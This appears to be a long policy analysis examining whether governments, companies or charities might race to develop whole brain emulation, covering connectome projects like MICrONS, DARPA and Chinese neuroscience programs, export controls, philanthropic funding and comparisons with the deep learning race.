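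They ask Congress for $30 million a year for five years, or $150 million in all. About $50 million would buy microscopes, robots and data storage, and the rest would pay for staff, supplies and computing. A temporary nonprofit would map five brains: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. They call these five species, but there are four, since both mice belong to the same one. The voles form lasting pairs and the mole-rats live in cooperative colonies, so comparing the brains might show which circuits go with which kind of social life. Everything would be open to the public.

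The schedule is ambitious, since the best synapse-level map of mouse brain today covers one cubic millimeter. The team would release a pilot volume of ten cubic millimeters in the first year and a complete mouse brain, about 500 cubic millimeters, by the end of the second. Marblestone and Payne expect the price of a mouse connectome to fall from billions of dollars to around $30 million, because labels that give neurons distinct molecular barcodes should help software trace them with much less human correction. Both know the method well but are not neutral about it, since Payne leads E11 Bio, which is developing it, and Marblestone co-founded the organization that set up E11 Bio.

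Even if the maps are finished on time, they may not do much for AI. Marblestone and Payne would label cell types and chemical signals as well as wiring, which would fill some but not all of the gaps in an ordinary connectome. Three of the four species would also be represented by a single brain each, so it would be hard to tell whether an unusual circuit is common to voles, for example, or unique to the one that was mapped. These problems matter less for the medical case, because the mouse maps would give researchers a healthy baseline to compare with mouse models of disease.

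Marblestone and Payne appeal to national advantage. They write that the project would "lock in US leadership" in several fields, and that the United States must have a biological blueprint for safe reward design. Yet they want to publish all the data, which Chinese laboratories could then download too. The equipment and the people who know how to run it would stay in the United States. This plan makes sense as industrial policy, but a government that expected brain maps to bring a decisive strategic advantage would be reckless to put them online.

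Kratsios kept the references to reward circuits, small mammals and medical uses. He left out the price and the schedule, and wrote of "more robust" AI systems instead of using the word "alignment". Neither version mentions emulation.

The neuroscientists quoted in The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics* argued mostly about money. Jason Shepherd of the University of Utah liked the idea of large joint projects but feared that this one would squeeze out curiosity-driven research. Jeff Lichtman of Harvard, a pioneer of connectomics, pointed out that the field began in universities and would never have existed if everyone in science were trying to get rich. Thomas Insel, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, called the report "kind of out of touch with the brutal reality" of American science. Nobody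 quoted in the article warned about falling behind another country or provoking one.

### How strategic is the language?

Governments have used international competition to justify their brain programs from the start. When Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative, he said he did not want the next job-creating discoveries to happen in China, India or Germany. Neelie Kroes, the European commissioner who announced the Human Brain Project, linked the flagship programs to Europe's standing as a "knowledge superpower". Politicians justify most of the research they fund in this way. Obama and Kroes were promising jobs and prestige, and neither suggested that the first country to understand the brain could dominate the rest.

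President Trump's letter commissioning the White House report is harsher. He warns that rivals abroad want to replace America as the leading producer of knowledge, and asks how to stay ahead of potential adversaries. But his examples of critical technologies are AI, quantum information science and nuclear technology, none of them brain research.

China comes closest to treating brain science itself as strategic. Its national plan for 2021 to 2025 called for major projects in fields that affect national security and overall development, and listed brain science alongside AI, quantum information and integrated circuits. The brain project in that plan covers the principles of cognition, a map of neural connections, brain disease, child development, and brain-inspired computing. Chinese scientists describe the program as one body with two wings, where the body is basic research on cognition and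 the wings are medicine and brain-inspired intelligence.

The last of these has obvious strategic value, because China's 2017 AI plan, which aims to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, includes brain-inspired intelligence among its research topics. Engineers in this field borrow principles from the brain to design chips and algorithms. They don't need to copy anyone's brain, and their success would probably reduce demand for emulations. The mapping work is also less threatening than it may sound. It concentrates on monkeys and traces which groups of cells send fibers to which regions, which gives much less detail than a connectome.

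China's newest plans move further toward products, specifically devices for living patients and customers. In the summer of 2025, seven government bodies aimed to build an internationally competitive brain-computer interface industry by 2030. These interfaces are devices that connect a brain to a machine. That October, the Communist Party named them as a future growth industry in its proposals for the 2026 to 2030 plan, along with quantum technology, fusion and robotics.

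None of the four programs names human emulation as a goal. The Human Brain Project came closest but gave up on it. A government therefore has very little basis in the public record for believing that a rival is trying to build one, although a suspicious analyst in Washington could cite the Chinese list, and one in Beijing could cite the line about locking in American leadership. The four programs have also cooperated through the International Brain Initiative, which dates from 2017 and works on common standards for sharing data. This sharing weakens the case for a crash program because a state can use much of what its rivals' civilian scientists learn without paying for the research.

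## What have defense and intelligence agencies paid for in brain research?

Armed forces and spy agencies announce much of the neuroscience they fund. The two main American funders of this work are the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the military, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), its counterpart for the intelligence agencies. American agencies hid some of their mind research during the Cold War, but these four programs have been public from the start.

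| Program | Purpose | Start | Money | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICrONS (IARPA) | better AI | 2016 | about $100 million | wiring map and recordings from a cubic millimeter of mouse brain |
| SyNAPSE (DARPA) | more efficient AI hardware | 2008 | about $100 million | low-power chip with a million artificial neurons |
| N3 (DARPA) | interfaces for soldiers | 2018 | $18 million to $20 million for some teams | laboratory experiments |
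| Restoring Active Memory (DARPA) | medicine | 2013 | about $40 million in first contracts | implants that improved memory in small studies |

### A cubic millimeter of mouse brain

MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) matters most for emulation because it combined a wiring map with recordings of the same neurons' activity. But IARPA wanted it to improve image-recognition software. In 2016, that software needed thousands of labeled examples and did badly when objects overlapped, while an intelligence analyst may have only one photograph to go on.

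Jacob Vogelstein, who managed the program, explained the plan in Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. Programmers can turn any theory of how the brain recognizes things into code in millions of ways, many of them bad. IARPA hoped to copy the right choices from brain tissue instead of guessing. The mathematician David Mumford admired the plan to collect data but was more skeptical that anyone could transfer the results to artificial networks.

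IARPA hired three teams. One planned to study rats, and another wanted to label every neuron with a DNA barcode, which nobody had done before. The third team, at Baylor College of Medicine, the Allen Institute for Brain Science and Princeton University, produced the published map, which covers part of one mouse's visual cortex.

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) describes the procedure. At Baylor, the mouse ran on a treadmill with its head held still and watched videos while a microscope filmed the glow of active neurons. In 14 scans over about a week, the team recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons. The mouse then went to the Allen Institute, where a machine cut the tissue into 27,972 slices, each 40 nanometers thick. People watched the machine in shifts for 12 days, ready to stop it if it was about to lose several slices in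 a row. Five electron microscopes imaged the slices over six months, and software at Princeton aligned the images and traced the cells. The team then matched the recordings to the map, using cell bodies and blood vessels visible in both as landmarks.

The resulting map, published in Nature in April 2025, contains more than 200,000 cells, not all of them neurons, and about 524 million synapses. The map is still incomplete. According to the Nature paper, the team had separated 84,035 neurons but had proofread the axons, or output fibers, of only 1,433. Experts had matched 15,439 of the recorded neurons to the map by hand, and automatic matching covered more neurons but made more mistakes. Each scan recorded only some of the neurons, so nobody has a recording of activity across the whole cubic millimeter at one moment.

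An axon needs 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week. At that pace, one person would need a few hundred to a few thousand years to correct the remaining axons. Better software will do much of this work.

### What IARPA got for its money

The program's effect on AI was modest. IARPA reports on its *MICrONS* page that in mid-2019 an algorithm informed by neuroscience outperformed the state of the art for the first time, and that the teams eventually delivered pattern-recognition software that handled noisy images better. IARPA had hoped for human-like performance from very few examples. AI companies made much more progress toward that goal by training larger networks on more data, without using maps of the cortex.

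John Ngai, who directs NIH's part of the BRAIN Initiative, is more positive. He writes in *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* that the answer to whether AI can learn from the brain is now closer to "yes". But most of the results he describes are about neuroscience, such as wiring patterns specific to certain cell types.

IARPA did not go on to map a whole mouse brain. NIH is paying for further proofreading of the cubic millimeter, and its BRAIN CONNECTS program grew out of MICrONS. An intelligence agency would be unlikely to leave this work to NIH if it expected brain emulation to decide who dominates the world. IARPA's decision makes more sense if the agency wanted better image recognition and found that it could get that elsewhere.

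MICrONS also produced an artificial network trained on the mouse's recorded responses to natural videos, described in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. Such models are sometimes called digital twins. The network learned to reproduce the neurons' responses without copying the wiring that produces them, so by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition it is closer to a simulation than an emulation. It also models only part of the mouse's visual processing and none of the behavior that follows.

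Sebastian Seung, who led the Princeton team, said in Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* that the mouse map opens the door to "a new era of realistic brain simulations", and that people will ask whether anyone can do the same for a human brain. But Forrest Collman of the Allen Institute told The New York Times (2025) that the human brain felt out of range and that the field was not going there soon.

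### Chips that borrow from the brain

Through its SyNAPSE program, DARPA paid IBM, HRL Laboratories and several universities to design AI chips that work more like brains, with memory next to the units that compute. Ordinary computers keep the two apart and use a lot of energy moving data between them. The program's long-term target was a machine with about 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would draw a kilowatt and fit into two liters.

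A foreign intelligence officer could easily have mistaken that target for an emulation program, especially after IBM simulated about 530 billion neurons on a supercomputer in 2012. But the simulated neurons were highly simplified, and nobody had scanned a brain to find out how to connect them. Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's work, said the result was not a biologically realistic simulation of a human brain.

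The main product was TrueNorth, a chip that IBM described in Science in 2014. It had a million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses and used about 70 milliwatts, less than a small light bulb. It could recognize objects in video efficiently, but the AI industry stayed with graphics chips, which are more flexible and can train networks as well as run them.

### Interfaces for soldiers and implants for patients

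In 2019 DARPA chose six teams for its Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology program, or N3, to develop brain-computer interfaces that healthy soldiers could use without surgery. DARPA wanted devices that could read from and write to several places in the brain at once, for tasks such as controlling drones and defending computer networks.

This is very difficult because the skull scatters light and blurs electrical signals. A team led from Rice University tried magnetism instead. It engineered fruit flies so that certain neurons responded to heat, injected magnetic nanoparticles, and switched on a magnetic field that warmed the particles. In 2022 the team reported that the flies spread their wings within about a second of the field switching on. The experiment is impressive but far from a helmet that lets a pilot fly drones by thought. DARPA has not announced an N3 device in military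 service.

DARPA also pays for medical research, partly because wounded soldiers need it. Its Restoring Active Memory program targeted memory loss after brain injury. A team from Wake Forest and the University of Southern California worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. The team built a mathematical model that predicted the activity of one part of the hippocampus from the activity of another, then stimulated the brain with patterns derived from the model. In a small study published in 2018, the stimulation improved patients' recall by about 35 percent.

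The model is a partial brain emulation in a very narrow sense, because it stands in for one step in one circuit. It helped patients use their own memories and could not have run without the patients' brains.

Whether armies would pay for emulation also depends on what they want from neuroscience. General James Rainey, who led the US Army's modernization command, wrote a foreword to *Human, Machine, War* (Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, 2025), an Air Force book about combining minds and machines. He argues that the Army's goal is "not to replace humans with machines" but to shift risk and work onto machines so that people can concentrate on judgment and command. Interfaces and AI assistants fit that goal. Emulations would replace the people, and ordinary AI would do many of the tasks Rainey has in mind more cheaply.

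### What is known about China's military

China's armed forces publish less about their research contracts, so outsiders have more trouble distinguishing what they do from what rivals accuse them of doing. In 2015 He Fuchu, a general who was then president of the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, argued that biotechnology would become the new "strategic commanding heights" of national defense, in areas ranging from biomaterials to "brain control" weapons. Elsa Kania and Wilson VornDick reported this in Defense One in 2019. His argument shows what a senior officer hoped for, but not that anyone had built such a weapon or had a program to build one.

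In December 2021 the US Commerce Department put the same academy and eleven of its institutes on the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organizations that the government considers a security risk. Exporters now need a license to send them anything covered by US export rules, and the department refuses applications by default. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021) says that they use biotechnology to support Chinese military users, "to include purported brain-control weaponry".

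That phrase is a vague allegation. The rules require "specific and articulable facts" for a listing, so officials presumably had some, but the notice gives none. Janes' *US blacklists more Chinese entities* also noted that the department did not elaborate. "Brain-control" could refer to a weapon that a soldier steers with brain signals or to one that interferes with an enemy's mind, and "purported" leaves it unclear whether officials believed the weapons existed. None of the eleven institutes has neuroscience in its name, and their subjects include toxicology, blood transfusion and veterinary medicine.

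According to a summary of press reports by CCAS, an Indian research center, a senior US official said at the time that China was trying to develop military uses of gene editing, human performance enhancement and brain-machine interfaces. This is one government's accusation against another, and even if it is true, it describes an attempt to improve soldiers' abilities rather than to copy their brains.

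### Controls on brain-computer interfaces

The US government has been considering restrictions on brain-computer interfaces since 2018, when the Commerce Department listed them among emerging technologies that might need export controls. In October 2021 the department used a Federal Register notice (2021) to ask for more advice on whether the interfaces could give the United States or an adversary "a qualitative military or intelligence advantage", for example by helping soldiers make decisions or operate unmanned vehicles. The department also acknowledged that 15 to 30 percent of people were thought to be unable to produce brain signals strong enough to use one.

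Companies and other respondents had already warned in 2018 that broad controls would hinder medical research and drive the work to countries without them. Presenters at the department's February 2023 conference on the question included a charity for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes patients and can leave them unable to speak. Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Officials, Advocates Warn BIS Against BCI Tech Export Controls* (2023) describes officials worrying that interfaces may eventually help foreign militaries and advocates defending the medical benefits. No export rule specific to the interfaces seems to have followed.

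The Treasury Department went further on October 22, 2026, when it proposed a rule that would bar Americans from most new private investments in Chinese companies that develop or make brain-computer interfaces. The ban would cover both headsets and implants, whether or not they had a military use, according to Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface companies* (2026). For quantum sensors, the proposal would ban investment only when the sensors are meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes. The public can comment until December 7, 2026, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Brain mapping is not among the biotechnologies that Inside BCI lists.

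The proposal came soon after a warning from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry* that China had approved what was thought to be the world's first commercial brain implant that spring, and that the commission feared the United States was falling behind in a technology with military uses. Its chair, Senator Todd Young, said that China was moving faster.

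*US Congressional Advisory Body Offers Ideas for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Hu, 2026), an article in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, suggests that the American report was probably a response to China. This exchange is much closer to a race than anything governments have said about connectomes. The article also mentions the commission's proposal for digital models of neural circuits. The commission wanted the models to predict how brain tissue behaves, so that engineers could design implants with better materials, coatings and batteries, though the proposal could be mistaken for an emulation program.

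### Has defense money made the field more secret?

No defense or intelligence agency is publicly paying anyone to emulate a human brain. A hidden emulation program would get more help from MICrONS than from the other work described here. It could download the recordings, images and wiring map from public servers, and the software for exploring them is free. Intelligence money has made connectomics more open. IARPA planned from the beginning to publish the data so that other scientists could contribute, and the MICrONS Consortium says that its methods also helped researchers reconstruct the wiring of a whole fly brain.

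IARPA had practical reasons for making the mouse map public. It needed university scientists, whose careers depend on publishing, and no single laboratory could analyze so much data. Brain-computer interfaces are closer to being products, so governments are more tempted to restrict them. Treasury's proposed rule would bar American funds from buying private stakes in Chinese headset companies, but it would not stop Chinese laboratories from downloading the mouse map.

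Public contracts give some idea of how much work a state would have to hide in a classified program, though they cannot rule one out. MICrONS involved more than 150 researchers at 22 institutions. After nine years, they had mapped about one five-hundredth of a mouse's brain and had not finished proofreading the map.

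## Could companies or foundations get there before any state?

Charities and companies do much of the brain mapping that an emulation would need, often with public grants. Most of them want to treat disease or improve AI. Of the groups below, only Eon Systems, a small startup, openly aims to copy human minds.

| Group | Money | Aim | What it shares | Is emulation a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHMI's Janelia campus | charity funds and outside grants | wiring maps of the fruit fly | finished maps | no |
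| Allen Institute | $400 million for its newest program | brain atlases, gene therapies | atlases, maps, recordings | no |
| Wellcome | grants toward the fly maps | health research | cost studies, maps it funds | no |
| Google's connectomics group | company research budget | tracing software, maps of small brains | software and maps | no |
| E11 Bio | donations | a cheap mouse connectome | methods, first dataset | partly ("brain simulation") |
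| Eon Systems | $3.5 million in seed funding | emulating a mouse, then people | some code | yes |
| Stanford Digital Brain Project | no total stated | predicting brain activity from scans | promises free data and models | no |
| Davi Bock's microscopy project | $19 million | imaging for labs without the equipment | images from earlier fly work | no |

### Who pays for the maps

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, runs its own research campus, Janelia, in Virginia. Google's connectomics group has worked with Janelia for a decade and wrote much of the software that traces cells in brain images. One of its programs starts from a single pixel and finds every other pixel that belongs to the same cell. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026), who both work in the Google group, hope that maps of the brain's wiring will eventually help doctors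 treat Alzheimer's disease, depression and schizophrenia. They write that modeling the human brain "remains out of reach".

The Allen Institute in Seattle, which helped map the cubic millimeter of mouse brain, is now putting far more money into medicine. BioCentury's *Allen Institute launches atlas-to-therapy push in neurodegeneration* (2026) reports that the institute is spending $200 million of its own on gene therapies for diseases that destroy neurons. The Bezos family is adding $100 million, and Amazon's cloud business, NIH and a patient group are together adding another $100 million. But some of the institute's scientists take emulation seriously, including Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the 2025 survey with Zanichelli and colleagues.

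This work is only partly private. The main funders of the 2024 map of a female fly's brain were NIH, the US National Science Foundation, Britain's Medical Research Council, Princeton University and Wellcome, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. NIH is also paying the Allen Institute to map ten cubic millimeters of mouse brain, according to the institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque*. This funding already gives governments some influence over these laboratories.

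One of the newer projects is less relevant to emulation than it may sound. Davi Bock, whose lab took the 21 million images behind the 2024 fly map, is now at the University of Vermont. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes his plan to take on many small imaging projects for researchers who lack the equipment, instead of looking for another "Mount Everest" to map.

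Researchers at Stanford want to build the most detailed digital model of the human brain. They will scan volunteers who watch, listen, remember and describe scenes, then train a network to predict the brain activity (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, *Stanford Digital Brain Project*, 2026). The MRI scanner resolves details of about a millimeter, but a cubic millimeter of cortex holds thousands of neurons. They hope that adding faster magnetic recordings and data on behavior will let the model infer much finer detail. Even if that works, the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

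### Why philanthropy leads

Marblestone and Payne argue in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that companies are unlikely to pay for a fully open connectome because it is a public good. One person can use it without leaving less for others, and its maker cannot easily charge for it. If a mouse connectome cost $100 million and a company could capture 5 percent of the value it created, the total value would have to reach $2 billion for the company to break even. A charity could also count the 95 percent that goes to others as a success.

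The public-good argument explains why companies don't pay for fully open brain maps, but it doesn't rule out their paying for closed ones. A company could keep its map private and sell access, as Celera Genomics tried to do with the human genome around 2000. Closed maps have been unattractive mainly because nobody knows what products they would lead to, or when.

The work is also too large for an ordinary university lab, as Kratsios argues in the White House plan. Virtual Fly Brain's *The history of fruit fly connectomics at Janelia* (2026) describes an effort that began in 2008 and took almost 20 years to produce a complete map of a fly's brain and nerve cord. Refining one imaging method took nearly a decade. Seven electron microscopes then ran for a year, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

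E11 Bio is an attempt to assemble a similar team without a permanent campus. It is a focused research organization, a temporary nonprofit that works like a startup but gives its results away. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* puts the usual budget for such an organization at $50 million to $100 million over five to seven years. E11 Bio's donors include former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, according to Convergent Research's *E11 Bio*.

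E11 Bio aims to reduce the cost of human proofreading. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts Wellcome's estimates for mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopes. Aligning the images and tracing the cells would add about $800 million to the cost of imaging and proofreading, for a total of $8 billion to $22 billion. Storing the raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion.

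E11 Bio has neurons make random combinations of protein tags, so that software can recognize the same cell in different images. Its 2024 demonstration used 18 tags, each either present or absent, which gives $2^{18}$ = 262,144 combinations, far fewer than the 70 million or so neurons in a mouse. Giving each neuron its own label would take at least 27 tags, and random assignment would still produce duplicates. But duplicates cause trouble only when the two cells are close together. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports that E11 Bio expects to work with partners to deliver a mouse connectome in five years for $100 million.

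Payne lists simulating "our own brain circuitry in detail" among the possible benefits, along with AI and medicine. This aim is broader than emulating a particular person, but achieving it would help anyone who wanted to do so.

### The people who want emulation

Nonprofits have supported emulation itself on a much smaller scale. In 2023 the Foresight Institute in California invited thirty researchers to a meeting near Oxford to ask whether emulation could arrive soon enough to reduce the risks from AI. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) lists prizes of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 for the best projects. One speaker, from the brain-preservation company Nectome, thought that scanning every synapse in a human brain could take a year and cost less than $100 million. The estimates for current methods run from $4 billion to $100 billion.

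E11 Bio's co-founder Todd Huffman attended, as did Michael Andregg, who now runs Eon Systems. Andregg is hurrying because of AI, not rival states. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) argues that uploaded people could think fast enough to keep up with superhuman AI while keeping their own values. A founder who believes this has to beat the AI companies, and might take safety shortcuts to do it even if no government were interested.

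Eon started with very little money for such an aim. Untapped Ventures, one of its investors, describes a $3.5 million seed round and a plan to emulate a complete mouse brain within two years. That sum would pay for 3.5 percent of a $100 million mouse connectome, which would still not be an emulation. In its announcement, the investor also credits the Allen Institute and Princeton with mapping a whole mouse brain, when they had mapped about one five-hundredth of one. Investors may fund emulation because they misunderstand how close it is, and government officials could make the same mistake.

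The Flourish mentioned in recent discussion of brain emulation is almost certainly the startup that Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who earlier led the creation of Internet Explorer, founded in 2025 with the former Amazon executive Rob Williams. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that Bezos provided about a fifth of the $500 million and that the round valued the company at $2.5 billion. Flourish wants to design AI that uses much less electricity, and it plans to use electron microscopes in its own laboratory to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be basic units of processing. It had no commercial product when it was raising the money, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*.

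Flourish's funding shows how quickly private money can change the field, though Flourish doesn't aim to emulate anyone. It raised more in one round than the $429 million Congress gave the whole BRAIN Initiative for 2026. Flourish's investors could pay for a complete mouse connectome several times over at E11 Bio's price.

The largest technology companies could spend much more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to The Next Web, which is over six times the highest of those estimates for scanning a human brain. These companies also own many of the chips that emulations would run on. A company could therefore reach emulation before any state if its managers came to believe it was feasible and profitable.

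### Will the data stay open?

The charities have made openness normal. Anyone can download Janelia's fly map, and AWS announced that E11 Bio's first dataset is free on Amazon's cloud. *Open Access Policy*, the terms for another brain-mapping dataset, lets outsiders publish their findings without naming the original team as co-authors, as long as they cite the team's paper.

Companies benefit from this without having to share their own work. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the company's virtual fly as built by integrating published components, most of them from academic labs. The Decoder reported that Eon had published the code for its brain model but had not released the new part that connected it to the body. That omission is small, but Flourish has a stronger reason to keep secrets because its investors are paying for designs that competitors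 don't have.

So venture money probably won't make the existing maps private, but it could keep later work private, and that work matters most if brain modeling is the last bottleneck. A company might combine free connectomes with its own recordings and find a reliable way to infer how neurons behave. If it kept that method private, foreign governments couldn't download it or tell how close the company was to an emulation.

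### How a government could take over

The US government has several ways to take control of private research, but all of them have gaps.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can issue a secrecy order forbidding a patent applicant to disclose an invention when a defense agency considers disclosure dangerous. Breaking an order can mean two years in prison. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received an order for a device that encrypted data. The National Security Agency had requested the order but backed down within months after his university protested. These orders apply only to inventions that somebody tries to patent, so emulation researchers could avoid them by keeping a method as a trade secret or publishing it before officials noticed.

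Classification is hard to use against private research because officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, controls or pays for. They also can't classify basic research that isn't clearly related to national security. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes certain information secret no matter who produces it. In the early 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission used this power to make KMS, a Michigan company working on laser fusion, follow its security rules as a condition of continuing the work. Congress would have to pass a similar law to give officials the same power over brain models.

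A government can use emergency production powers to get equipment more easily than scientific discoveries, which a company can't deliver on request. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, US presidents have ordered companies to put government contracts ahead of other customers, as President Trump did in March 2020 to make General Motors prioritize ventilators. A later president might demand microscopes or time on AI chips in the same way. Seizing a company's laboratory would be legally risky, because the Supreme Court made President Truman return the country's steel mills after he seized them in 1952.

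A government could also pay for the work. IARPA got the mouse map from a nonprofit and two universities through contracts alone. Buying a company gives more control and can stay secret for decades. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and sold rigged machines to foreign governments. Journalists exposed the full story in 2020. For emulation, a purchase would work better than force, because the scientists who understand an unfinished model could resign if the state took it from them.

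China's government would face fewer obstacles. Its 2017 intelligence law requires organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and a Chinese company that challenged a demand in court would have little chance of winning.

### A delay or a prize?

Governments have a good reason to wait while private groups lead. As long as charities publish their brain maps, a secret program that repeated the work would spend billions of dollars on data its rivals could download. Officials can also follow the field's progress without spying.

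Openly published brain maps make a later crash program cheaper for everyone. The longer states wait, the less work remains before a first emulation, so private work could delay a race but also shorten it. A company that kept a working model to itself would be a more tempting target. Its home government could buy the company, and a foreign government that feared such a purchase might steal the model first.

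For now the delay looks more likely, since nobody has much worth seizing. Outsiders could rebuild most of Eon's simulated fly from published parts, and Janelia has already given its map away. That would change if a company built a model of a mammal's brain that could learn and nobody else could reproduce it.

Foreign officials may not care much whether the owner is private. Every group in the table except Wellcome is American, and so is Flourish. A Chinese official could see these charities and startups as an American lead that the US government could take over whenever it chose.

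## Why do states race over deep learning and not over brain emulation?

Governments could fund, buy or take over brain emulation research, but none is publicly known to have tried. By contrast, the United States and China compete openly over deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, which learn by adjusting the connections in large artificial networks. Yet emulation, like deep learning, might provide a workforce that runs on computers.

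States probably race over deep learning and not brain emulation mainly because deep learning makes money at every stage of its development, so companies had built a large industry before governments began to fight over it. Emulation is also obscure, but that could change quickly.

### The race that already exists

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and China is building up its own chip industry. Kratsios's White House plan of July 2026 includes AI among its national missions, and some Americans have called for an AI Manhattan Project. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but it makes an AI lead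 hard to keep, because a rival can gain some of a model's abilities by asking it questions.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about where the danger in the race to build it lies. Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got, so she thinks a faster and more open race might be safer.

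James Fearon, another contributor, doubts that AGI would let any country disarm a nuclear rival. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys or keep its weapons systems off computer networks. But Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack first because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was impossible.

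Shulman's scenario for emulation, which also ends with one country disarming the others, faces the same obstacles. Mistaken fears could start a race over emulation too, but for now governments seem to have such fears only about AI.

Most technologies never cause a race of this kind. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity have mainly strengthened the countries that spread them widely through their economies, which were not always the ones that invented them. Where that holds, a government can let other countries invent the technology first. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 reflects a similar view even of AI, since its targets are for how many people and businesses use it.

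According to Kratsios's plan, US companies committed more than $400 billion to AI infrastructure in 2025, while *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* guesses that emulation research gets a few tens of millions of dollars a year worldwide.

| What the money is for | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, US companies' commitments in 2025 | over $400 billion |
| NIH's whole BRAIN Initiative, 2026 | $429 million |
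| BRAIN CONNECTS, NIH's brain-mapping program | about $30 million a year |
| Emulation research worldwide | low tens of millions a year |

At that rate, the companies committed as much money to AI every 40 minutes as BRAIN CONNECTS spends in a year. Most of the AI money is private and invested for profit, so it does not measure how much governments fear each other, but it does give them something to compete over.

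### Deep learning pays along the way

Suppose a technology takes five stages to develop, each with a 50 percent chance of success, and the work ends at the first failure. If only the last stage pays, the expected return as a share of the prize is

$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%.$$

If each completed stage pays a fifth of the prize, the expected return is

$$\tfrac{1}{5}\,(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125) \approx 19\%.$$

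Both technologies have the same expected cost, which is a little under twice the cost of one stage because most attempts stop early. So to break even, an investor needs a prize worth 62 times the cost of a stage with the first technology, but only 10 times with the second.

These odds are invented, but deep learning looks like the second technology and emulation looks more like the first. OpenAI was selling access to its GPT-3 language model in 2020, two years before ChatGPT made such models famous, and each generation of models has helped raise money for the next. Armies and spy agencies could use image recognition long before anyone had a system that could hold a conversation.

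An emulated fly would excite neuroscientists but have few customers. A commenter on the online essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* says that even an emulated mouse might not bring in revenue soon enough to attract venture capital. Brain maps have medical value before emulation is achieved, but most of that value goes to patients and the public rather than to investors.

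This explains companies' behavior better than governments'. Suppose each of the five stages cost $10 billion. The prize would then have to be worth $620 billion to justify the investment. Four technology companies together plan to spend more than that on AI infrastructure in 2026. A government that expected emulation to bring dominance would consider the project a bargain, even at a 3 percent chance of success. So uneven payoffs can keep governments out only if they also doubt that the prize is that large or that they could win it.

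Companies strongly influence how a race begins. They had spent about a decade turning deep learning into products by the time Washington restricted chip exports, so officials could see what the technology did, who led and which equipment a rival would need. Brain emulation has no comparable industry from which officials could learn these things.

### More spending makes AI better in a predictable way

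In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text, $L$, falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, $C$, to train it:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Ten times as much computing power reduces a language model's error by about 11 percent. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of its computing power. This trend doesn't show exactly which new skills a larger model will have, but it gives developers good reason to expect that a much larger budget will produce a better model. A government can draw the same conclusion about a rival's budget.

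The closest equivalent in brain emulation is the falling cost of mapping a neuron. That trend predicts the price of a map, but a cheaper map doesn't make a brain model work better. Modelers also have no agreed measure of success to plot against spending. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), by MxSchons, the company that coordinated the 2025 survey, compares 12 landmark brain simulations on ten biological features. Most reproduce connections well, but few have been tested much against real behavior.

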